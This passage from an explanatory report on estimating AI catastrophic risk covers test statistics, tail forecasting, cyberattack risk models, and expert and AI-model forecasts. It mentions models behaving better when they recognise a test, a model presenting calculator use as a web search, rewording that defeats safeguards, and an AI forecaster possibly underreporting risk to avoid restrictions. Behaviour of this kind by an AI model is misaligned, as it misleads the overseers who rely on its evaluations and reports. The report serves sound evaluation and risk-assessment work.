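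Running more prompts is an inefficient way to improve on this. Kaur calculates that one attempt by a skilled tester can provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts, if the tester would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. For conventional software, mathematical proof can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If a proof rules out failures on all but a millionth of inputs, about 3,000 failure-free runs on the remaining inputs support an upper limit of one in a billion on the overall failure rate.

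### What a test must share with real use

The rule of three assumes independent runs. If an evaluator tries 100 prompts ten times each, and every prompt either always fails or never does, the 1,000 runs count as only 100 independent observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt, it is about 1.6%. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* deals with the same problem in children who had repeated dental treatments. With no adverse events, the researchers couldn't estimate the correlation, so they calculated limits for values of 0, 0.5 and 1.

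Developers' reports don't always give enough information for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% reported without the number of runs may not mean zero failures, since 3 in 1,000 also rounds to 0%. Some developers also count up to 30 attempts at a task as one result. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 clean runs doubles to 0.6%.

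The test inputs also have to resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI by replaying the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and letting an unreleased model write the next reply. Their forecasts of misbehavior rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for how often the model used the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The error came mainly from differences between the test software and the real product.

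Replaying conversations also made the test harder to recognize. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, more runs of that test without a failure don't make the limit any more reliable.

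Attackers are harder to represent because they choose their inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked another AI model to reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading prejudice, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from under one in a million to 19% with the most effective of 25 rewordings. An average failure rate over ordinary prompts is therefore a poor guide to the risk from someone who keeps rewording a request until it works.

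### Forecasting failures before they appear

An evaluator can learn more from a clean test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast the most dangerous query in a much larger set. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect test queries from the same distribution as the queries expected in use.
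2. For each query, estimate the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior.
3. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that score higher, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries in use. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

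The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. The upper tail of many distributions approaches a Gumbel distribution, for which log S falls linearly as the score rises.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of p by the same fraction, which is three quarters in the invented example below.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest query elicits the behavior |
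|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 340 |

An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

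Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many more samples. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate that broader chance with fewer samples. They alter a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, then give each answer less weight the more the alteration raised its probability. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it requires access to the model's weights.

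The extrapolation is harder to fix. It assumes that the line continues far beyond the test and that the test includes the kinds of queries that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which specially optimized attacks make up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one, so the line describes only the milder prompts. The method also failed on real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset. For all eleven models tested, it underestimated the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

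Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, and recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

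The shape of the tail can also differ between models. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a similar pattern of very low success rates in most of the models it examined, but not in one version of Llama 3. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show how much an assumed shape can matter in a related problem, forecasting the result of many tries at each task from only a few. With 16 tries per task, the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 tries was uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600. Adding tasks could not remove this uncertainty, although more tries per task could reduce it.

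Even with a good method, the evaluator has to decide whether overestimating or underestimating a risk is worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small models. A method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized heavily, while the paper's own method often did best when both errors were penalized equally. For a possible catastrophe, an estimate that is somewhat too high may be safer than one that is too low.

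### From a yearly rate to a probability

Once an analyst has an expected number of events per year, the next step is to find the chance of at least one. If events occur independently at a yearly rate λ, the chance of none is exp(−λ), so

probability of at least one = 1 − exp(−λ)

| Expected events per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
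| 3 | 95% |

Below about 0.1 events per year, the rate and the probability of at least one event are nearly the same. At one event per year they are far apart. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and put the chance of at least one harmful answer a day at about 1. But one is the average number of harmful answers a day, and more than a third of days would have none. The last row of the table is the rule of three in reverse. If a test would produce three failures on average, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one.

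For a period of several years, the analyst adds the yearly rates before converting the total to a probability. A constant rate of 0.01 per year gives a 9.5% chance over ten years. If the rate starts at 0.01 and doubles every year as AI improves, the total after five years is 0.31, which gives a 27% chance.

### The size of the harm

The probability of "at least one" incident doesn't distinguish minor incidents from disasters. An exceedance curve includes severity by giving, for each level of damage D, the yearly chance of an incident that costs more than D. Murray and colleagues recommend forecasts of the form "a 5% chance of more than $1 billion in damage", and each of these gives one point on such a curve.

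To see why the whole curve matters, take two invented types of cyberattack. Each causes two incidents a year on average, with an average loss of $50 million per incident, so the expected loss is $100 million a year for both. They differ only in how the losses vary:

- With a thin tail, the chance that an incident costs more than D is exp(−D/$50 million).
- With a heavy tail, every incident costs at least $10 million, and the chance that it costs more than D is ($10 million/D)^1.25.

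| Damage from one incident | Yearly chance, thin tail | Yearly chance, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | 24% | 11% |
| More than $300 million | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| More than $1 billion | 1 in 240 million | 0.6% |
| More than $10 billion | Practically zero | 0.04% |

The thin-tailed attacks are more likely to cost over $100 million, but only the heavy-tailed ones have a realistic chance of passing $1 billion, the threshold California's frontier AI law uses in defining catastrophic risk. An insurer with thousands of similar policies might care mainly about the average loss, but a government that has to cope with the worst year would treat the two kinds of attack very differently. *R-BED* argues that a small expected loss never makes an irreversible harm acceptable.

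Heavy tails also make past losses a poor guide to the expected loss. In the heavy-tailed example, incidents above $1 billion account for 32% of the expected loss but occur only about once in 160 years. A 20-year record has an 88% chance of containing none, in which case its average would usually be too low. If the exponent were 1 instead of 1.25, the expected loss would be infinite unless the analyst set a maximum loss, and the estimate would then depend on that maximum.

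AI could change the number of attacks, the damage each one does, or both. Doubling either doubles the expected loss. With the heavy tail, doubling the number of attacks raises the yearly chance of passing $1 billion from 0.6% to 1.3%, while doubling the damage from each raises it to 1.5%. With the thin tail, doubling the number of attacks still leaves the chance below one in 100 million, but doubling the damage from each raises it to about one in 11,000.

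### Adding up the scenarios

An analyst who has estimated several separate scenarios can add up their expected losses, and can do the same with their yearly rates of incidents above a given level. If three scenarios produce incidents above $1 billion at yearly rates of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001, the total rate is 0.01, and the chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 1%. Two attacks that cost $600 million each would also bring the year's damage above $1 billion, so estimating the chance that total yearly damage exceeds a limit requires a simulation that adds up all the incidents in each simulated year.

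When scenarios overlap, adding their rates counts some events twice and makes the sum too high. Suppose one scenario covers attacks on hospitals and another covers attacks by criminal groups, with yearly rates of 0.006 and 0.005. If criminal attacks on hospitals account for 0.002 of each, the correct total is 0.009, not 0.011. When the analyst doesn't know the overlap, *R-BED* recommends treating the sum as an upper bound on the combined rate of the scenarios included.

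Double counting within a scenario makes the estimate too low. If a security filter stops half of all attacks, and the analyst counts it in the success probabilities of two steps, the estimate will be half what it should be. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out any step that could fail only for a reason an earlier step already covers.

Missing scenarios are harder to correct for. Murray and colleagues' lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations in cybersecurity alone, and they select a small set based on past incidents, plausibility and how AI might help. Even all 560 would not cover every scenario. Engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor or aircraft might fail, but Jackson and colleagues argue that this isn't possible for general-purpose AI, which people can use for almost anything.

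If the estimates for the selected scenarios are accurate and don't overlap, their sum is a lower bound on the total risk. If the sum exceeds a risk limit, the total does too, but a sum below the limit doesn't show that the total is acceptable. Analysts sometimes have enough data to scale the sum up to a rough total. For example, if the selected types of attack caused 40% of past damage, they can divide the sum by 0.4, but this works only if AI increases damage from the other types by the same proportion. The rough total also leaves out attacks that were impossible before AI.

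## Using expert judgement to link scores to risk

Analysts have no past outcomes with which to fit a curve relating scores to risk, so they usually rely on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and uncertainty ranges from experts. The analyst describes an AI system at several levels of capability, asks experts how large the risk would be at each level, and draws a curve through their answers. US nuclear regulators also use elicitation to estimate the risk of power plant accidents.

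### A pilot on one step of an attack

The research organization SaferAI tried this on a single step of a cyberattack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large American company and now has to create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of success at this step without AI.

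The pilot measured AI capability with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs). Each exercise has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team needed. The researchers chose five with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the group's chance if this were the hardest task its AI could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per task to read about it, answer alone, discuss it and revise their answer.

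The experts' estimates were 30–35% for AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else in the attack changed, expected harm would rise 1.2- to 1.4-fold in the first case and 1.6- to 2.6-fold in the second.

These figures come from very few people. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two for misreading the questions. The experts also worked in two separate groups, which came to different conclusions. The table gives the averages of the final answers for the first four tasks.

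| First solve time of the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, unlike the messy work of building real malware, and that few criminals would know how to use an AI well. At 244 minutes, Group A's estimate was 33 points above the baseline and Group B's was 8 points above. Both groups had the same information about the AI, so a more precise benchmark score would not have settled their disagreement. Murray and colleagues call this the inference gap. They conclude that "building more CTFs won't help" and recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift trials.

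Group A's average fell slightly between the second and third tasks. One member thought the 123-minute task was more tedious than creative, and that an AI that could solve it might therefore not be much use for anything else. Some participants felt pressure to raise their answer each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The scenario also left out details that mattered, including how well the company defended itself and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once.

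### Nine complete attacks

SaferAI's next project covered whole attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state's best hackers stealing weapon designs. Two cover ransomware, one against small businesses and one against large companies, and two cover sabotage of power utilities.

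Each model multiplies the four factors in the formula for annual harm. The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as gaining access to a network or moving through it. A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack.

The baseline for ransomware against small businesses assumes 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. An attempt has a 6.4% chance of getting through all the technical steps, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these figures gives losses of about $102 million a year.

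To check the baseline, the researchers calculated the criminal income it implied. Each group of ten criminals would collect about $2.1 million in ransom a year. Scaled up to all criminals doing this kind of work, that comes to about $600 million, fairly close to the $813 million in ransom payments that one analytics company counted worldwide in 2024. But the check covers only ransom, which makes up a fifth of the modeled damage. The rest is the victims' recovery costs.

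An outside expert also reviewed each baseline. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of 12 probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring evidence that reviewers can catch large errors, though it was a single test with one person.

#### From benchmark results to an indicator

The models use scores on two benchmarks to represent AI capability: Cybench and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from bug bounty programs, which pay people to report flaws. Each factor is linked to one of the two benchmarks, and some of the matches are poor. For example, the models use Cybench to help estimate the chance that a victim pays the ransom, although neither benchmark tests negotiation.

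As in the pilot, the input is the hardest task the AI can solve, and the experts assume it can solve every easier task too. Real results don't always fit this assumption. An OpenAI coding agent running o3 solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. To convert this into a single level, Murray and colleagues added the ranks, which gives 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including rank 15 would take the sum past 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The agent had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder tasks. The ranking came mostly from an AI system, with a human expert checking part of it.

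#### Two rounds of estimates

The elicitation followed a procedure called IDEA, for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part. For each factor and each level of AI capability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts first worked alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then revised their answers alone. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts didn't have to agree.

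With ten factors and five levels of capability, one model required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round. The nine human experts therefore gave estimates for only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the estimates for the other eight. It answered as five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a network defense specialist, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

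The human experts differed in how they expressed uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and how far their best guesses were from the group average ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert also gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline stated in the question, and may have overlooked the baseline.

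#### From estimates to annual loss

The next step turns each set of answers into a probability distribution. For probabilities, the researchers used the beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used the PERT distribution, which has a mean of

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an expert thinks 20 groups most likely but anything from 10 to 90 possible, the mean is 30.

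A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the factors, and each run uses the answers of a single expert, picked at random. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attempts and the chance of success, and another thinks it will change neither. Using the same expert for both factors in each run gives an average 2.5-fold increase (the average of 4 and 1), while picking an expert separately for each factor would give a 2.25-fold increase.

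The result is a distribution for the expected loss per year. Its width reflects how unsure the experts are about that average, not how much losses vary from year to year, so it is not an exceedance curve. If 5% of the simulated values were above $1 billion, that would not mean a 5% chance of losing more than $1 billion in a given year. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the risk when losses have a heavy tail, and recommend modeling the tail separately.

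#### Results

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI with the abilities of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. The expected loss rose most for amateur phishing. The simulated experts attributed this increase to AI's existing ability to write personalized emails and research their recipients. A hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised the estimates further. In the models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario.

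In the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, modest changes add up. The table gives the baseline for each of the five technical steps that AI could affect, followed by the simulated experts' most likely values.

| Step | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gain higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
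| Move through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypt the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Although no step improves by more than 17 points, the changes multiply to raise the chance of a complete attack from 6.4% to about 10% in the first case and 13% in the second. These estimates are rough because they use the most likely values, whereas the simulation uses whole distributions.

Murray and colleagues call their results "illustrative at this time" and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't adapt. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Their risk models also leave out some links between factors, such as a better chance of success attracting more attackers. The AI of October 2025 is now more than a year old, so the estimates for an AI that solves every task may fit current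 AI models better.

#### How the simulated experts differed from people

The human experts and the experts simulated by Claude both estimated values for the model of ransomware against small businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

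Gaps of that size matter because the factors multiply. If the simulated experts' estimates are 70% lower than the human experts' on two factors and the same on the rest, their total is 9% of the human total. For this scenario, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

There is no data to show which group is closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues report an earlier comparison in which the simulated experts agreed with one of two groups of human experts. Like Group B in the pilot, the simulated experts doubted that success on capture-the-flag tasks would help real attackers much. If Group A was right, the estimates for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if that AI can also solve all the easier ones.

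In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk with the AI of October 2025 was below the baseline. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. This could happen for a while, but a lasting fall in risk is hard to believe because attackers can stop using a tool that doesn't help them.

Murray and colleagues found another, purely statistical cause. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long tail of high values, while the simulated experts tended to give narrow, even ranges. For example, the range of 10 to 90 groups, with 20 most likely, has a mean of 30. If a simulated expert keeps 20 as the most likely value but gives a range of 15 to 25, the mean falls to 20. The expected loss then drops by a third, even though the expert thinks AI makes no difference to the number of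 groups. If this effect lowers each of the four factors by 10%, the expected loss falls by 34%.

The narrow ranges also lowered some factors in scenarios whose total risk rose, so those increases may be too small. Asking the simulated experts to also estimate the baseline in the same format would remove much of the problem.

### Asking for the final risk

Experts can also estimate the final risk directly, without estimating each step. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, used this approach for biology in a 2025 survey. Williams and colleagues asked for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, first with no conditions and then given a series of hypothetical AI capabilities. The survey, published as *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, supplied the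 results in the table and the laboratory success rates in Righetti's model.

| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies keep their most advanced models on their own servers and protect them against attempts to get around refusals, and the law requires companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. Respondents judged that together these measures would cut the added risk from 0.95 points to 0.1, or by about nine tenths, if they worked as intended. The survey didn't test whether they would.

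The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. If half of all non-experts could make influenza virus, that would be much more direct evidence of danger than a high score on a written test, yet the median estimate for that result is slightly lower. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that many experts raised their estimates by about the same amount for any alarming result, without working out how many more people could carry out an attack.

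The 1.5% may also include risk from later, more powerful systems, on top of the effect of the capability itself. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. An expert who was asked to imagine that it had happened by early 2026 might conclude that AI was advancing faster than they had thought, and so expect much more powerful systems by 2028.

o3 matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. But in FRI's next survey, conducted after August 2025, the median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was 0.3% again, not the 1.5% that experts had given for this case. The respondents were a different mix of people, the new definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result. Even so, what people say they would believe after a test result seems to be a poor guide to what they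 believe once it arrives.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

That second survey concerned Active Site's laboratory trial of novices. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group of novices would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
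| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast of 27% was about five times too high. A true success rate of 27% would have produced about 21 successes instead of four, and chance can't explain a gap that large.

The respondents were less clearly wrong about the relative benefit of AI. Their medians imply that AI would make success about 2.25 times as likely, which is inside the trial's 95% interval. The virologists did worst on the success rates, but their medians imply the smallest benefit, about 1.3 times. The differences between the forecaster groups were not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that general forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of virology.

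In the two surveys, experts made errors in opposite directions. They underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. An expert who makes both mistakes could give a reasonable estimate of the final risk by accident, but would still misjudge what each new test result means for that risk.

#### How the result changed estimates of risk

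Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A success rate one fifth of what the experts had expected lowered their median risk estimate by only a third. This can be reasonable, because the estimate also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by trained biologists or states.

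#### Almost a straight line

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine that the trial was repeated in 2026 with newer models, and to estimate the risk at different success rates in the AI group. The answers give three points on a curve. The last two columns compare these points with a straight line through the first and last, and with a risk proportional to the success rate.

| Success rate with AI | Median risk in 2028 | Straight line | Proportional |
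|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.74% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.0% |

The estimates are very close to the line, which has the equation

risk = 0.19% + 0.022 × success rate

Each extra percentage point in the success rate adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk, whether the rate is near 5% or near 50%. But raising the rate tenfold, from 5% to 50%, raises the total risk only about fourfold, because the line gives a risk of about 0.19% even if no novice could complete the tasks. That remaining risk presumably comes from accidents and more skilled attackers.

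There are only three medians, each rounded to one decimal place, so the true curve could bend somewhat in either direction. Respondents who answer several versions of a question in a row may also space their answers evenly without much thought. Still, the shape matches Righetti's model, which also gives a straight line if intent stays fixed.

As in that model, the line starts from a success rate among people, not from a benchmark score, and forecasters predicted that rate wrongly in 2025. After seeing the result, the median respondent expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. On the line, 11% corresponds to a risk of about 0.43%.

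### Splitting the risk or estimating it whole

SaferAI's nine models and FRI's surveys take different approaches to the same problem and have nearly opposite strengths. Murray and colleagues favor splitting the risk into steps but give arguments on both sides.

One argument for splitting is that smaller questions are easier to answer. An expert who has seen many break-ins may know roughly how often attackers manage to move through a company's network, but nobody has experience of how much AI will add to the world's yearly losses. Researchers can also match each step to benchmarks that test similar skills and see which step a safeguard should target. Experts who disagree can see where, while those who only compare overall estimates, such as 0.1% and 1%, learn much less about why they differ. In the pilot, the two groups learned that they disagreed about whether success in hacking exercises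 carries over to real malware, which an uplift trial could investigate.

The argument for asking experts directly is that they know more than a model contains. An expert estimating whether a state could break into a network can allow for every method they have heard of, including ones they would not think to list, while a model leaves out any method its builders didn't think of. Experts may also picture different methods when asked about separate steps. If one imagines a slow, quiet attack and another a fast, noisy one, their combined answers may describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

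The methods also differ in how much expert time they take. One of SaferAI's models can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, while FRI's survey covered 13 AI capabilities at once.

Much of the disagreement is about whether errors cancel. Suppose a model multiplies ten factors, and experts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 on each. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.6. If the errors all go in the same direction, the product will be wrong by a factor of about 58. A direct estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of ten is less accurate than the model in the first case and more accurate in the second.

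Direct estimates vary widely. In the survey before Active Site's results, the middle half of respondents gave risks from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial result and each other's forecasts. The studies of epidemics and computer worms suggest that direct estimates are also more reliable for relative increases than for totals. But the errors in a split model are unlikely to be independent, because an expert who thinks AI is very useful will tend to raise every factor, and all the experts may share a mistake.

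Murray and colleagues stop splitting a step when there is data on how often it succeeds but not on why, which is a sensible compromise. For example, records suggest that about 30% of ransomware victims pay, so there is little reason to model each victim's decision unless AI is likely to change it. Where there is no such data, an analyst can ask the same experts to estimate both the separate steps and the total, then ask them to explain any large difference. A total well above the product of the steps may mean the model is missing a route.

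### When AI systems make the forecasts

SaferAI used an AI system to fill in parts of a model. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) went further in September 2026 with the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI systems forecast the final risk. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the first results.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from AI models every week. Four models made the first forecasts: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The institute chose them by their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with no more than one from each model family. Each model runs its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and the dashboard shows the median of the four.

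The main question is whether AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked human experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel a similar question, in a round of questions introduced in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Four AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
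| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The AI forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The models' forecast of the risk within the next 12 months was 0.01%. Together with the other figures, this implies a yearly risk of about 0.14% for the rest of the decade and 0.3% from 2031 to 2050.

AIRO also links these forecasts to capability scores. Each model predicted the highest score on Epoch AI's index six months ahead, then estimated the risk if the actual score was at the 75th percentile of its prediction. Assuming that score raised the forecast for 2030 by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. As with the 1.5% in FRI's earlier survey, a higher score may raise the estimate partly because it suggests faster progress later.

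The best argument for AI forecasts is their record on other questions. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's forecasting benchmark. AI systems can also answer hundreds of questions about different dates and levels of harm without tiring, and repeat this the following week. But a benchmark can only score forecasts of events whose outcomes are known, and skill at those may not carry over to a catastrophe that has never happened.

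#### The circularity objection

It is somewhat circular to ask AI systems how dangerous AI is. In SaferAI's project, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's benchmark results helped set the current level of AI capability, and the same model then estimated how much an AI at that level would help attackers. If the model was wrong about what such systems can do outside a test, the error would affect all eight scenarios for which it was the only source of estimates.

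AIRO's models also draw on existing opinion. They were trained on text that includes people's arguments about AI risk, and they may find the expert panel's results or AIRO's earlier forecasts when they search the web. Agreement between the AI and human forecasts would then be weaker evidence than it looks. The four models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they probably also share some errors with each other.

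A more serious worry is that an AI system pursuing its own goals might report a low risk to avoid restrictions. Its forecasts would then be least reliable when the risk was highest. Nothing in AIRO's results suggests that this has happened, and its forecasts are higher than the human experts'. Still, people should give less weight to a low forecast from an AI system than to a high one.

The forecasts can still be useful despite these problems. Human experts also read each other's work, and some have careers or investments that depend on AI. Researchers can test an AI forecaster in ways they can't test a person, such as by rerunning it without web access or with the published forecasts removed from its search results.

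Another problem with AIRO, which is easier to fix, is that its forecasters change as AI improves, because it uses the models with the highest capability scores. If a new model replaces Opus 5, whose forecast for 2050 was the lowest, the median could rise even if nothing in the world had changed. FRI could separate the effect of changing models from the effect of changes in the world by having the old and new groups of models answer the same questions for a few weeks.

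## Checking risk estimates against events

Human experts and AI systems can agree on a risk estimate and both be wrong. The usual way to judge forecasters is to compare many of their past forecasts with what happened. This is easy for forecasts of rain, harder for elections and close to impossible for catastrophes.

### Reliability tables and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they state. A reliability table checks this by grouping forecasts with the same stated probability. Here is an invented record of 100 forecasts.

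| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 40% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The forecaster looks too cautious in the middle row, but this may be luck. If the true chance of each of those 30 events were 40%, at least 15 would still happen about 18% of the time.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, puts the whole record into one number:

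Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The record above scores 0.155. In that record, 36% of the events happened, so someone who said 36% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.23, because they would never separate likely events from unlikely ones.

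A single event is weak evidence of calibration. In 2016, HuffPost gave Clinton a 98% chance of winning and FiveThirtyEight gave her 71%. She lost, so their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.96 and about 0.5. If she had won, HuffPost would have had the better score.

Election forecasters can collect a long record. A model of a British general election produces 650 constituency forecasts for a single night, and researchers can also test it on past elections. Tufte, for example, tested the cube rule on 132 elections. The 650 forecasts are not independent tests, because a national polling error affects them all. If the errors in any two constituencies have a correlation of 0.1, the average of all 650 errors is only as informative as the average of ten independent ones. Forecasters therefore need data from many elections as well as many constituencies.

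### How long it would take to check a 0.3% risk

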